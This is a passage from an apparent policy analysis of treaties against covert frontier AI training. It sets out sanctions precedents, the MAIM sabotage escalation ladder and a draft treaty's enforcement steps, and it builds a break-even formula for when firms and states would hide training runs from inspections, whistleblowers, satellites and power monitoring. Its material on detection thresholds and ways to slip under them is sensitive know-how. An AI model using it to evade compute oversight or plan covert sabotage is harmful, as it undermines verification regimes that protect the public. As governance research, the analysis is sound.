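| Response | Concealment | Known nuclear work | Wider conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions, 2006–10 | Large part: undeclared experiments, then the plant near Qom | Large part: Iran refused to suspend enrichment | Small part |
| Oil and bank sanctions, 2012 | Some | Most | Some |
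| Renewed US sanctions, 2018 | Little | Some: the US thought the deal too weak | Large part: missiles and armed allies |
| Return of UN sanctions, 2025 | Some: sites that inspectors could no longer see | Most: enrichment beyond the agreed limits | Some |
| Israeli and US strikes, June 2025 | Some | Large part | Large part |
| War from February 2026 | Little | Some | Most |

President Trump announced the American sanctions of 2018 14 months before inspectors verified that Iran had exceeded the nuclear deal's limits, so they can't be a penalty for secretly breaking it. In 2025, by contrast, Britain, France and Germany complained both of "clear and deliberate" violations and of sensitive sites that nobody was monitoring, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*.

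Nobody has measured how much of Iran's economic loss in 2012–15 was due to concealment. If it was a quarter, concealment cost Iran about 12% of a year's output. A quarter could be too low, because the early secrecy made other governments distrust everything Iran later declared. Japan enriches uranium openly under inspection and faces no sanctions for it, although Japan is also an American ally.

### When a treaty partner stops holding back

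Russia secretly broke an arms control treaty and suffered little for it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but Russia developed one. The United States accused it publicly in 2014, and Russia denied the charge. The only direct penalty came in December 2017, when the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies that had worked on the missile. Russia still had the missile when the United States left the treaty in 2019, and kept it afterwards.

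Washington's departure did hurt Russia, because it freed the United States to build such missiles too. If a great power is caught breaking an AI treaty, its largest loss may likewise be that its rivals are free to resume frontier training. Each rival could then have 40 times as much computing power as a hidden project with 500,000 H100e. The cheating state would start months or a few years ahead, but it would be badly placed to win the race that followed.

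If discovery causes the treaty to collapse, how much the state loses depends on how much it valued the treaty. A state that joined reluctantly might even welcome the collapse, but one that joined because it feared superintelligence would lose the treaty's protection, and its own people would be in danger too.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a state that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and to remove its large chip clusters from its territory or permanently disable them, even if its partner has cheated. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to give up its chips because the other cheated, so the state that was cheated would probably ignore the procedure and start training at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice and mention North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons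 programme despite sanctions.

### Sabotage and military attack

Sabotage lets a rival act without a vote or a public accusation. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed many of Iran's enrichment centrifuges around 2010. The damage delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that AI projects already face the same threat. They reason that if one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would face either domination by that state or an AI that nobody controlled. Both would threaten their survival, so they would disable the project before it finished. Knowing this, no state would try. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear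 doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder that starts with spying on developers' messages and devices. The next step is covert measures, such as stealing a model's weights or making a training run fail in ways that look like ordinary faults. The ladder then moves to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical attacks on the same targets, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, since construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars.

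MAIM needs no treaty, and it applies to open projects as well as hidden ones. Hiding a project adds risk because rivals can't tell what it is for. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states accept inspections so that others do not attack data centres that only serve consumers, but a hidden site can't get this protection. However, rivals have to find a hidden site before they can sabotage it, and a run just above a treaty's limit is far from a bid for world dominance. For most covert runs, r for sabotage should therefore be well below what one might infer from MAIM.

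The loss also depends on when the training is discovered. If a rival destroyed a site with 100,000 H100s during training, the state would lose the run and about $4.6 billion in chips and buildings. Once the model is finished, the state can copy it elsewhere, so bombing the data centre no longer removes it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on the lessons of arms control, says detection this late "provides information, not a warning". A rival would gain less from attacking at that stage, though it might still want to prevent the next run.

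Some governments attack a secret program without waiting for a formal finding. Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor in September 2007, before any inspector had seen it. The IAEA's board referred Syria to the Security Council in 2011, and the Council took no action. The board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States joined nine days later. Such an attack takes months to prepare, so the finding can't have been its main cause, but the finding gave the attackers a public justification.

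In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, killed Iran's supreme leader and began a much larger war. American and Israeli officials cited Iran's nuclear programme, but also its missiles, regional allies and massacre of protesters, so not all of the war's damage can be attributed to nuclear secrecy. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the 2025 strikes, and the Congressional Research Service considers the effect of both campaigns on Iran's enrichment unclear.

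The main objection to relying on such threats is the risk of escalation. Iran responded in 2026 by attacking American allies and blocking the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. The Pentagon put its own spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November. A nuclear power could do far more damage. Governments that have bombed nuclear sites to stop a weapons programme have done so only in countries without nuclear weapons, namely Iraq, Syria and Iran.

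Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit the danger of escalation with agreed escalation ladders, better cyberweapons and data centres far from cities. But their own diagram of an American superintelligence project shows escalation as a possible outcome whether or not China sabotages the project. Against a nuclear power, the threat is credible mainly for low-level, deniable sabotage, which can delay a project but may not stop it.

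### The enforcement ladder in the draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would turn these responses into a formal sequence:

1. A member that suspects a breach notifies the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. (The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.)
2. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, it can ask the treaty's Executive Council for help, including an inspection of the suspected site. Once the Council agrees, the accused state has 24 hours to let inspectors in.
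3. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, members may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities.

The attacker has to explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other members may not retaliate against an attack that meets the treaty's conditions. The attack must end once the threat has gone, and the Council reviews it afterwards.

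The ladder is much faster than the process Iran faced, but ambiguous evidence could still block it. The Council decides on inspections by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could refuse an inspection of its own territory. The accuser would then have to drop the matter or act alone. The treaty lets a single member take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", but its rules do not define how much evidence that is. A false alarm might lead to an unjustified attack on a smaller country, or could start a war between nuclear powers if the accused is China or the United States.

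More sensors would not remove this problem. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt that government was willing to accept rather than a seismological finding, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated penalties, such as closer inspection or a suspension of market access. These penalties would make L smaller than an airstrike would, but governments are more likely to use them, so they may raise the expected loss.

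MIRI, the institute behind the draft, replies that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would enforce the treaty even at the risk of military retaliation. That is plausible if they believe it strongly. But a government that cheats has probably concluded that it can control such an AI, and it may doubt that its rivals would start a war to stop it. Only the cheating state's belief about r can deter it, so the estimator has to judge that belief as well as the true value of r.

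### Three kinds of state

A large economy that controls key supplies is hard to punish. In August 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened Iran's trading partners with sanctions but admitted that imposing them immediately could "blow up the global financial system" (Ben Ari, 2026, *Trump's Iran 'economic D-Day' lands as another threat*). If the United States hesitates to sanction those countries, it would probably hesitate to impose a full embargo on China over one secret training run. American allies would find it just as hard to punish the United States, which supplies their chips, cloud services and defence.

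A middle power that imports its chips has no such protection. The exporting countries can stop its supplies with little harm to themselves, and it has neither the market nor the weapons to make them reconsider. An alliance with Washington would help it, as South Korea's case suggests, but would also give Washington more ways to pressure it privately.

A state already under heavy sanctions has less left to lose, but it can still be hurt. Before the war, the World Bank expected sanctions, including the reinstated UN ones, to shrink Iran's economy by 2.3% in 2026 (Global Sanctions, 2026, *UK Parliament Library publishes Iran 2026 outlook briefing*). In August, Iran's leaders still worried that further economic punishment could set off unrest (Hafezi, 2026, *Battered by war, Iran’s rulers wary of more economic pain and unrest*). At the end of November, sanctions brought down Bank Sepah International,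 an Iranian-owned bank in London. But analysts cited by Gornall (2026, *Will ever-tightening economic squeeze force Iran to make concessions?*) doubted that more hardship would make the leadership compromise. A high L therefore does not guarantee that a state obeys.

The next table estimates L for each kind of state if its $1 billion training run on 100,000 H100s is discovered. The chances and sizes of the losses are assumptions, chosen to be consistent with the cases above. For example, the sanctions on the middle power are a quarter as severe as those on Iran in 2012–15 and last half as long.

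| | Large economy with key supplies | Middle power that imports chips | State under heavy sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | $20 trillion | $1 trillion | $400 billion |
| New sanctions for two years | 10% chance of losing 1% a year: $40 billion | 50% chance of losing 3% a year: $30 billion | 80% chance of losing 1% a year: $6.4 billion |
| Chip cut-off costing $10 billion | 50% chance: $5 billion | 80% chance: $8 billion | Already in place |
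| Loss of the $4.6 billion site and chips | 5% chance: $0.2 billion | 50% chance: $2.3 billion | 50% chance: $2.3 billion |
| Wider attack costing 10% of a year's output | Not included | 1% chance: $1 billion | 10% chance: $4 billion |
| Total (L) | About $45 billion | About $41 billion | About $13 billion |
| Share of yearly output | 0.2% | 4% | 3% |

The large economy and the middle power lose similar amounts in dollars, but the middle power loses almost twenty times as much relative to its size, so its government would feel the loss far more.

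The large economy's total is also the least reliable, because it leaves out war and the possibility that its rivals abandon their own restraint. A 0.1% chance that discovery leads to a war costing a full year's output would add $20 billion to L.

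## Calculating the premium at which a firm and a state give up

A government may hide a $1 billion training run even if discovery would cost it $45 billion, provided it values the model highly and thinks discovery is unlikely. The break-even premium, which is the largest extra cost an actor would accept to keep the run secret, combines these judgements into one number. With plausible inputs, a firm facing a ban gives up at a few times the cost of training openly, or at any premium if it thinks discovery is more likely than not. A state's decision depends much more on what other governments would do to it than on cost.

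### The break-even rule

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Suppose an offence brings a gain of Y, the punishment costs the offender f, and the chance of punishment is p. The offender's expected utility is then

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

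where U is the value the offender puts on each outcome. For someone who is neutral about risk and cares only about the average result, this comes down to Y − pf, the gain minus the expected punishment.

A covert training run has the same structure, except that discovery costs the actor part of the model's value as well as a penalty. As in the earlier estimates, k is the cost multiple, p the exposure probability and L the exposure loss. The calculation needs four more quantities:

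- C is the cost of the open run.
- V is what the hidden model is worth to the actor, beyond the best it could have done within the rules.
- S is the cost of keeping people and accounts quiet.
- r is the share of V that the actor keeps after exposure. (In the estimate of a state's losses, r was the chance of a particular response.)

If the secret holds, the actor ends up with V − S − kC. If it comes out, the actor ends up with rV − S − kC − L. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected result of hiding:

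V[1 − p(1 − r)] − S − pL − kC

An actor that obeys a ban gains nothing from the run and pays nothing for it, so hiding makes sense only if this result is above zero. Setting it to zero and solving for k gives the highest cost multiple the actor would accept:

k* = {V[1 − p(1 − r)] − S − pL}/C

The break-even premium is k* minus 1. If k* is 1.5, for example, the actor would pay up to 50% more than the open cost to hide the run. If k* is below 1, the actor would not hide the run even at no extra cost, and if k* is negative, the actor would refuse even if somebody else paid for the whole run.

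### A banned run

The table applies the formula to a firm and a state that each want to do a banned $1 billion training run. All inputs are illustrative, and dollar amounts are in billions.

| | Firm | State |
|---|---|---|
| Open cost (C) | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the hidden model (V) | 10 | 50 |
| Cost of silence (S) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Share of value kept after exposure (r) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Exposure probability (p) | 0.3 or 0.6 | 0.5 |
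| Exposure loss (L) | 8 | 20 or 80 |
| Highest acceptable cost multiple (k*) | 4.7 or −0.4 | 28 or −2 |

The firm's model is worth 0.5% of a company valued at $2 trillion. Its exposure loss is close to the $7 billion that a scandal on Volkswagen's scale would cost a firm with $50 billion in revenue. The firm keeps little of the model's value after exposure because the authorities would make it stop using the model. A state has no authority above it and can keep using the model unless a rival destroys or copies it, so its r is much higher. The state's two values of L lie on either side of the $41 billion to $45 billion estimated earlier for a middle power and a large economy.

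With a 30% chance of exposure, the firm can expect to keep $7.3 billion of the model's value. Subtracting $0.2 billion for silence and $2.4 billion for the expected exposure loss leaves $4.7 billion. The firm would accept a cost multiple (k*) of up to 4.7, a premium of 370%. That is above the physical multiple of 3.5 for a firm that buys chips on the black market and conceals its site. If the chance of exposure is 60%, the expected value falls to $4.6 billion and the expected loss rises to $4.8 billion. k* is then −0.4, so the firm obeys.

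The state can expect to keep $40 billion of the model's value and spends $2 billion on secrecy. An exposure loss (L) of $20 billion lowers the net value by $10 billion and leaves a k* of 28, more than fifteen times the highest physical multiple estimated for a state. If L is $80 billion, k* falls to −2. No realistic change in the price of chips or buildings would change k* as much.

The earlier estimates of L would not deter the state either. With the other inputs unchanged, k* is 15.5 for a large economy that loses $45 billion, 17.5 for a middle power that loses $41 billion, and 31.5 for a heavily sanctioned state that loses $13 billion. The last two values of k* are probably too high, because a weaker state would find it harder to turn a secret model into $50 billion of advantage.

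### How likely discovery has to be

An estimator often has a fair idea of k and wants to know how good detection must be. Solving the same equation for p gives the exposure probability above which the actor gives up:

p* = (V − S − kC)/[V(1 − r) + L]

The numerator is the profit if the secret holds, and the denominator is everything the actor loses if it doesn't. If k is 3, which is roughly the physical multiple for a run spread over many small sites, the firm's threshold is 6.8/17, or 40%, and the threshold for the state with an exposure loss of $80 billion is 45/100, or 45%.

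If the state would lose only $20 billion, the formula gives 45/40, which is more than 100%. Even certain discovery would not deter it, because it would keep $30 billion of the model's value and bear only $25 billion in costs and losses. The same is true of any actor for which rV is greater than S + kC + L. Better detection can't deter such an actor unless other governments also increase L or find a way to take the model away.

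Raising k lowers the firm's threshold much more than the state's. If k rises from 1 to 3.5, the firm's threshold falls from 52% to 37%, but the threshold for the state with an $80 billion loss falls only from 47% to 44.5%.

Evidence from past whistleblowers suggested a 5% to 37% chance of a leak over two years if 300 insiders knew about the run. That whole range is below the 40% chance of detection at which the firm would give up, so employees alone probably would not deter it from a banned run. Inspectors, chip records or power data would have to make up the difference.

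*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses a simpler rule from the theory of inspections, under which an actor cheats if p is below gain/(gain + penalty). This is the rule above with r, S and the cost of the run set to zero. It leaves out what the firm spends, so it makes the firm look harder to deter than it is, with a threshold of 56% instead of 40%. It also leaves out what the state keeps, so it makes the state with a $20 billion loss look easier to deter, with a threshold of 71% when the state would actually cheat at any p.

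Deterring a firm takes far fewer inspections than detecting it with near certainty. For a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over about 130 small sites in the United States, Parshall calculates that about 2,650 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. On the same assumptions, about 450 a year would give the 40% chance of detection needed to deter the firm. But a firm that went ahead anyway would have a 60% chance of success.

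Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds a similar gap between deterring a violation and preventing one. In Gan's game, two states have agreed to pause frontier development. Each receives a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other does not find out in time, and 1.0 if the other finds out in time and resumes the race. A state gives up cheating when the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. At that threshold, a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so governments that can't tolerate a single successful violation need much better monitoring. The game includes no sanctions, because the prospect of ending the pause is enough to deter cheating. Gan acknowledges that the national values behind these payoffs are not based on evidence.

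### A run that is legal if declared

If the law only requires a report, the firm gains only the advantage of secrecy, A, such as less oversight or a later response from competitors. (This A is also different from the one used for a state's losses.) Hiding adds (k − 1)C to the cost of the run, so the break-even rule becomes

k* = 1 + {A[1 − p(1 − r)] − S − pL}/C

Suppose secrecy is worth $1 billion to the firm, exposure would erase all of that advantage, and the other inputs stay the same. With a 30% chance of exposure, k* is 1 + (0.7 − 0.2 − 2.4), or −0.9, so the firm should declare the run. An estimator who wrongly used the ban formula, with the model's full value of $10 billion, would get 4.7 and conclude that the firm would pay a large premium to hide the run.

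But an exposure loss of $8 billion is high for a missed report. The next table uses the legal losses estimated earlier for a firm with $50 billion in revenue. The last column is for a firm that trains in its own data centre at no extra physical cost, so k is 1.

| Exposure loss | k* at p = 0.3 | Exposure probability above which the firm declares |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million (California and New York penalties only) | 1.49 | 78% |
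| $430 million (moderate EU case) | 1.37 | 56% |
| $4 billion (severe EU case) | 0.3 | 16% |
| $8 billion | −0.9 | 9% |

State penalties alone would not deter a firm that gained $1 billion from secrecy. The assumption about A is doubtful, however, because current reporting rules do not stop a developer from training anything. With only $30 million at stake and a 30% chance of exposure, the firm would prefer secrecy only if it were worth about $300 million, most of which would be spent on keeping people quiet. A firm that skipped these payments would choose secrecy for a smaller gain, but its chance of exposure, p, would probably be higher.

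*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to a company under India's data-protection law. In its example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, while the maximum fine and reputational damage total 3.5 billion. A 2.9% chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes makes compliance the better choice. With a fine that large, the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than raising the fine further. The fine itself is a weakness in American AI reporting laws, because $30 million is small compared with what a frontier developer could gain or lose.

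### A firm under state cover

State cover protects a firm from penalties at home, but foreign customers, suppliers and courts can still punish it. Suppose state cover halves what the firm would lose if exposed under a ban, from $8 billion to $4 billion. If the chance of exposure also falls from 30% to 20%, the premium at which the firm gives up, k*, rises from 4.7 to 7.2.

The chance of exposure may well rise instead, since a project with government backing is a more attractive target for foreign intelligence services. If p is 50%, as in the state example, k* is 3.3, and the firm would accept a smaller premium than without its government's help. It would probably still go ahead, because with the state's sites and black-market chips its physical multiple is only 1.8. At that multiple, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 62% to deter it, compared with 37% for a firm with no cover and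 a multiple of 3.5.

A government might also let the firm keep using the model after other countries found out. If r rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the 62% threshold would rise to 100%. Protecting the finished model could therefore encourage the firm more than cheap chips or protection from fines.

### Which inputs matter most

The table shows how much k* changes if one input rises by 10% and the others stay the same. For the covered firm, p is 0.5.

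| Input that rises by 10% | Firm, banned run (k* = 4.7) | Covered firm (3.3) | State, L = 20 (28) | State, L = 80 (−2) | Firm, legal if declared (−0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, or A in the last column | +0.73 | +0.55 | +4.0 | +4.0 | +0.07 |
| p | −0.51 | −0.65 | −2.0 | −5.0 | −0.27 |
| L | −0.24 | −0.20 | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.24 |
| r | +0.03 | +0.05 | +1.5 | +1.5 | Not applicable |
| S | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
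| C | −0.43 | −0.30 | −2.5 | +0.2 | +0.17 |

For a firm facing a ban, the model's value matters most, followed by the chance of exposure. The order is reversed for a covered firm. The model's value also matters most for a state that expects a mild response, but p matters most for a state that expects a severe one. For a firm that could report the run, p and L are almost equally important, and A hardly matters unless it is much larger than $1 billion.

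An estimator will be wrong about some of these inputs by far more than 10%. Estimates of a state's chance of exposure over two years, based on historical cases, range from about 9% to near certainty. A secret model's value to a state has no market price, so an estimate of it could easily be off by a factor of five or ten. Chips and electricity are the easiest inputs to research, but they are of very little use in predicting what a state will do.

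Becker showed that raising the chance of punishment deters a risk-neutral offender as much as raising the punishment by the same percentage. In the table, raising p works better than raising L because L is only part of the punishment. Discovery costs the firm $17 billion, of which $9 billion is the lost value of the model. Doubling the fines leaves that $9 billion unchanged, but doubling the chance of finding the run doubles the whole expected loss.

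By the same arithmetic, spending an extra $1 billion on secrecy pays for itself if it lowers p by about 6 percentage points for the firm, 2.5 points for the state with $20 billion to lose, and 1 point for the state with $80 billion to lose. Heavier penalties thus give a state a reason to hide more carefully as well as a reason not to cheat.

### Rahman's ratings of countermeasures

Rahman rated how well different measures would work against non-state and state actors. The ratings are for runs spread over many small sites, so they apply only roughly to a run in one large data centre. The table lists the four measures he recommends and adds the input that each mainly changes.

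| Measure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Main input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | p |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | k and p |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | p |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | k |

The formula's results match the ratings for whistleblowers. If a reward programme doubled each insider's yearly chance of talking from 0.05% to 0.1%, the chance of a leak over two years at a firm with 300 insiders would rise from 26% to 45%. Under a ban, k* would fall from 5.4 to 2.1, which is low enough that many firms would give up.

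Rahman gives the programmes a low rating against states because one government can't easily reach insiders in another government's project. Even a surprisingly successful programme might not deter a state. If a state faces an 8% chance of a leak and a 30% chance of detection by other means, doubling the chance of a leak raises the total chance of detection from 36% to 41%. With $80 billion to lose, the state's k* falls from about 12 to 7, still far above what hiding would probably cost it.

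Cost explains part of the difference for chip controls. Rahman estimates that the memory limit would raise the cost of a covert 10^25 FLOP run by about 50%. An increase of that size, from a multiple of 3 to 4.5, would lower the firm's threshold for p from 40% to 31%, but the state's only from 45% to 43.5%. If higher costs were the only effect, chip controls would deserve a low rating against states. But a registry can also reveal missing chips, because the authorities would notice if many suddenly stopped reporting their location. That raises p for a state too, which makes a medium rating more plausible.

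The medium rating for inspections depends on where inspectors go. Rahman cites the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites. If inspectors chose 18 sites a year at random from the 235,000 that Parshall considers large enough to hide a small cluster, they would have about a 2% chance of finding at least one of 130 secret sites within two years. Inspections on this scale can work only if inspectors use tips, power data or intelligence to choose sites. Even perfect inspections would not deter a state with only $20 billion to lose, though they could still help other governments stop the training run.

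### Leaders who put no price on a lead

Cost-benefit analysis assumes that V is finite, but some leaders may see falling behind in AI as a threat to national survival. Baker and colleagues quote the view, from a Chinese discussion of AI policy, that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". American lobbyists have argued that strict safety rules would give China the lead.

A modest change in the model's value, V, can reverse the result. The state with an $80 billion exposure loss obeys if the model is worth $50 billion, but at a cost multiple of 3 it cheats if the model is worth more than about $56 billion. If the model were worth $500 billion, other governments would have to threaten a loss of $790 billion to deter the state at a 50% chance of exposure. When V is very large, L and k hardly matter, and the actor gives up only if discovery is almost certain and also deprives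 it of the model.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, found the same sensitivity in a model of two rival powers. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of winning an AI race at 1.5, and assumed a 10% chance that a race would end in catastrophe. A state would then cheat only if it thought this gave it more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. Their model treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, which they admit is unrealistic and may make cheating look less tempting than it is.

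V could also be much lower than leaders assume. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state would break an agreement on superintelligence only if it believed that another state was breaking it. V would then depend on how much the state trusts its rival. Suppose a secret model is worth $5 billion if the rival obeys and $95 billion if the rival is cheating. The state with $20 billion to lose, a 50% chance of exposure and a cost multiple of 3 would cheat if it believed the chance that its rival was cheating was above 15%. Inspections can therefore deter a government from cheating by reassuring it about its rival, which lowers V, even if they do little to raise its own p.

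### Executives who gain while others pay

A firm's executives decide whether to go ahead with a banned run, and they may gain or lose very different amounts than its shareholders do. With a 60% chance of exposure and a cost multiple of 3, the run has an expected loss of $3.4 billion for the firm. An executive who owns 0.5% of the shares bears $17 million of that. If the executive also expects a $50 million bonus for a successful model, the 40% chance of receiving it is worth $20 million. The executive therefore has an expected gain of $3 million, even though the shareholders have a large expected loss.

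The executive also risks dismissal. Suppose the job is worth $20 million to the executive and exposure would end it with 93% probability, the rate among managers named by American authorities in false-accounting cases. The expected cost is $11 million, enough to make the executive refuse even without counting prison. Some executives may also refuse a run that shareholders would welcome. Becker defined an offender's gain to include "psychic" income as well as money, so the estimate should also allow for ambition, loyalty and conscience. If the estimator knows who makes the decision, the calculation should be done for that person as well as for the company.

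Government leaders also bear only a small part of the loss themselves, because sanctions fall mainly on the population, and a leader who controls the press and the courts may stay in power despite them. If leaders count only a quarter of an $80 billion loss as their own, the state behaves as if L were $20 billion, and detection alone cannot deter it.

### Limited cash

k* measures what an actor would be willing to pay, which may be more than it has. A firm with a k* of 4.7 would have to find up to $4.7 billion for the run and $0.2 billion for silence before the model earned anything, and it could hardly tell a lender what the money was for. If it had $2.5 billion to spend, its real limit would be a cost multiple of 2.3. The state with a k* of 28 would need $30 billion, almost two-fifths of the $76.5 billion that the United States budgeted for its national intelligence programme in 2024. Few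 governments could hide a sum like that, so the budget would probably stop such a project long before the break-even premium did.

A firm also can't lose more than it owns. If exposure caused an $8 billion loss, the owners of a start-up worth $500 million would lose only the company. With L at $0.5 billion and a cost multiple of 3, the firm's threshold for p rises from 40% to 72%. The start-up could not normally afford a $3 billion covert run, but a wealthy backer or a government could pay for one. Regulators should therefore consider who finances a small developer as well as how much the developer could lose.

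### Misjudged odds

An actor bases its decision on what it believes the chance of discovery to be. If the firm facing a ban thinks p is 20% when it is really 50%, it calculates a k* of 6.4 instead of 1.3. At a cost multiple of 3, it goes ahead and can expect to lose $1.7 billion. Parshall therefore argues that inspectors should base their detection target on how the evader sees the risks and rewards. This is awkward for intelligence services, which keep their best methods secret and so can't use them to deter anyone.

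Simple uncertainty about p is less of a problem. The formula is linear in p, so an estimator who thinks 10% and 70% are equally likely can use the average, 40%, and get the right expected result. This works only if the actor is neutral about risk and the other inputs don't vary with p. A cautious board might refuse a gamble even when its expected result is favorable, while a government that is already losing a race might accept an unfavorable one.

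### Risk that grows with size and time

The formula treats p as a single number, but a larger or longer run gives other people more chances to notice it. Rahman points out that lowering one of these risks raises the other. An actor can shorten the run by using more chips, but that requires more sites, staff and spending. Estimators should therefore calculate k* for several realistic combinations of size and duration and use the highest result, because the actor will choose the plan that suits it best.

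The longest worthwhile training run depends on how quickly other developers' chips, methods and budgets improve, because a long run can fall behind one that starts later. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI to put this limit at about four and a half months at today's growth rates, and at about two years if a treaty slowed progress. If the chance of discovery is 30% a year and the secret only has to last through training, p for the firm facing a ban is 12.5% for the shorter run and 51% for the longer one, and k* falls from 7.7 to 1.1. A slowdown gives inspectors more time, but it also makes the hidden model more valuable. If the firm had to keep the model secret while using it, p would be higher in both cases.

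The size of the training run has an equally large effect. On Parshall's figures, about 270 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding, within two years, part of a 10^27 FLOP run spread over small sites. The chance falls to 26% for a 10^26 FLOP run and 3% for a 10^25 FLOP run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Reaching California's threshold in 90 days takes 26,000 H100s, which is well above that line, while reaching the EU's takes 2,600, which is below it.

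Power use can also reveal a long run inside a known data centre. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method that can distinguish training from serving users, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Their detection rates are for five-minute windows, and a 90-day run contains almost 26,000 of these. If 1% of windows produced a false alarm, an honest data centre would have about 260 alarms over the 90 days. If hidden training raised the rate to 1.5%, there would be about 390, far too many to attribute to chance if the windows are independent. Such meters would matter most for a firm that trains in its own data centre, where hiding otherwise adds nothing to the physical cost.

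Time can help the cheating state too. In Gan's example, a state that is behind would need 12 months to catch the leader if it began cheating at the start of a pause, but less than six months if it began two years later, because its computing power keeps growing. Monitoring that gave a 32% chance of timely discovery at the start would then give only about 17%, which is too low to deter cheating. The two states would have to roughly double their monitoring, which would cost each more than it gains from the pause.
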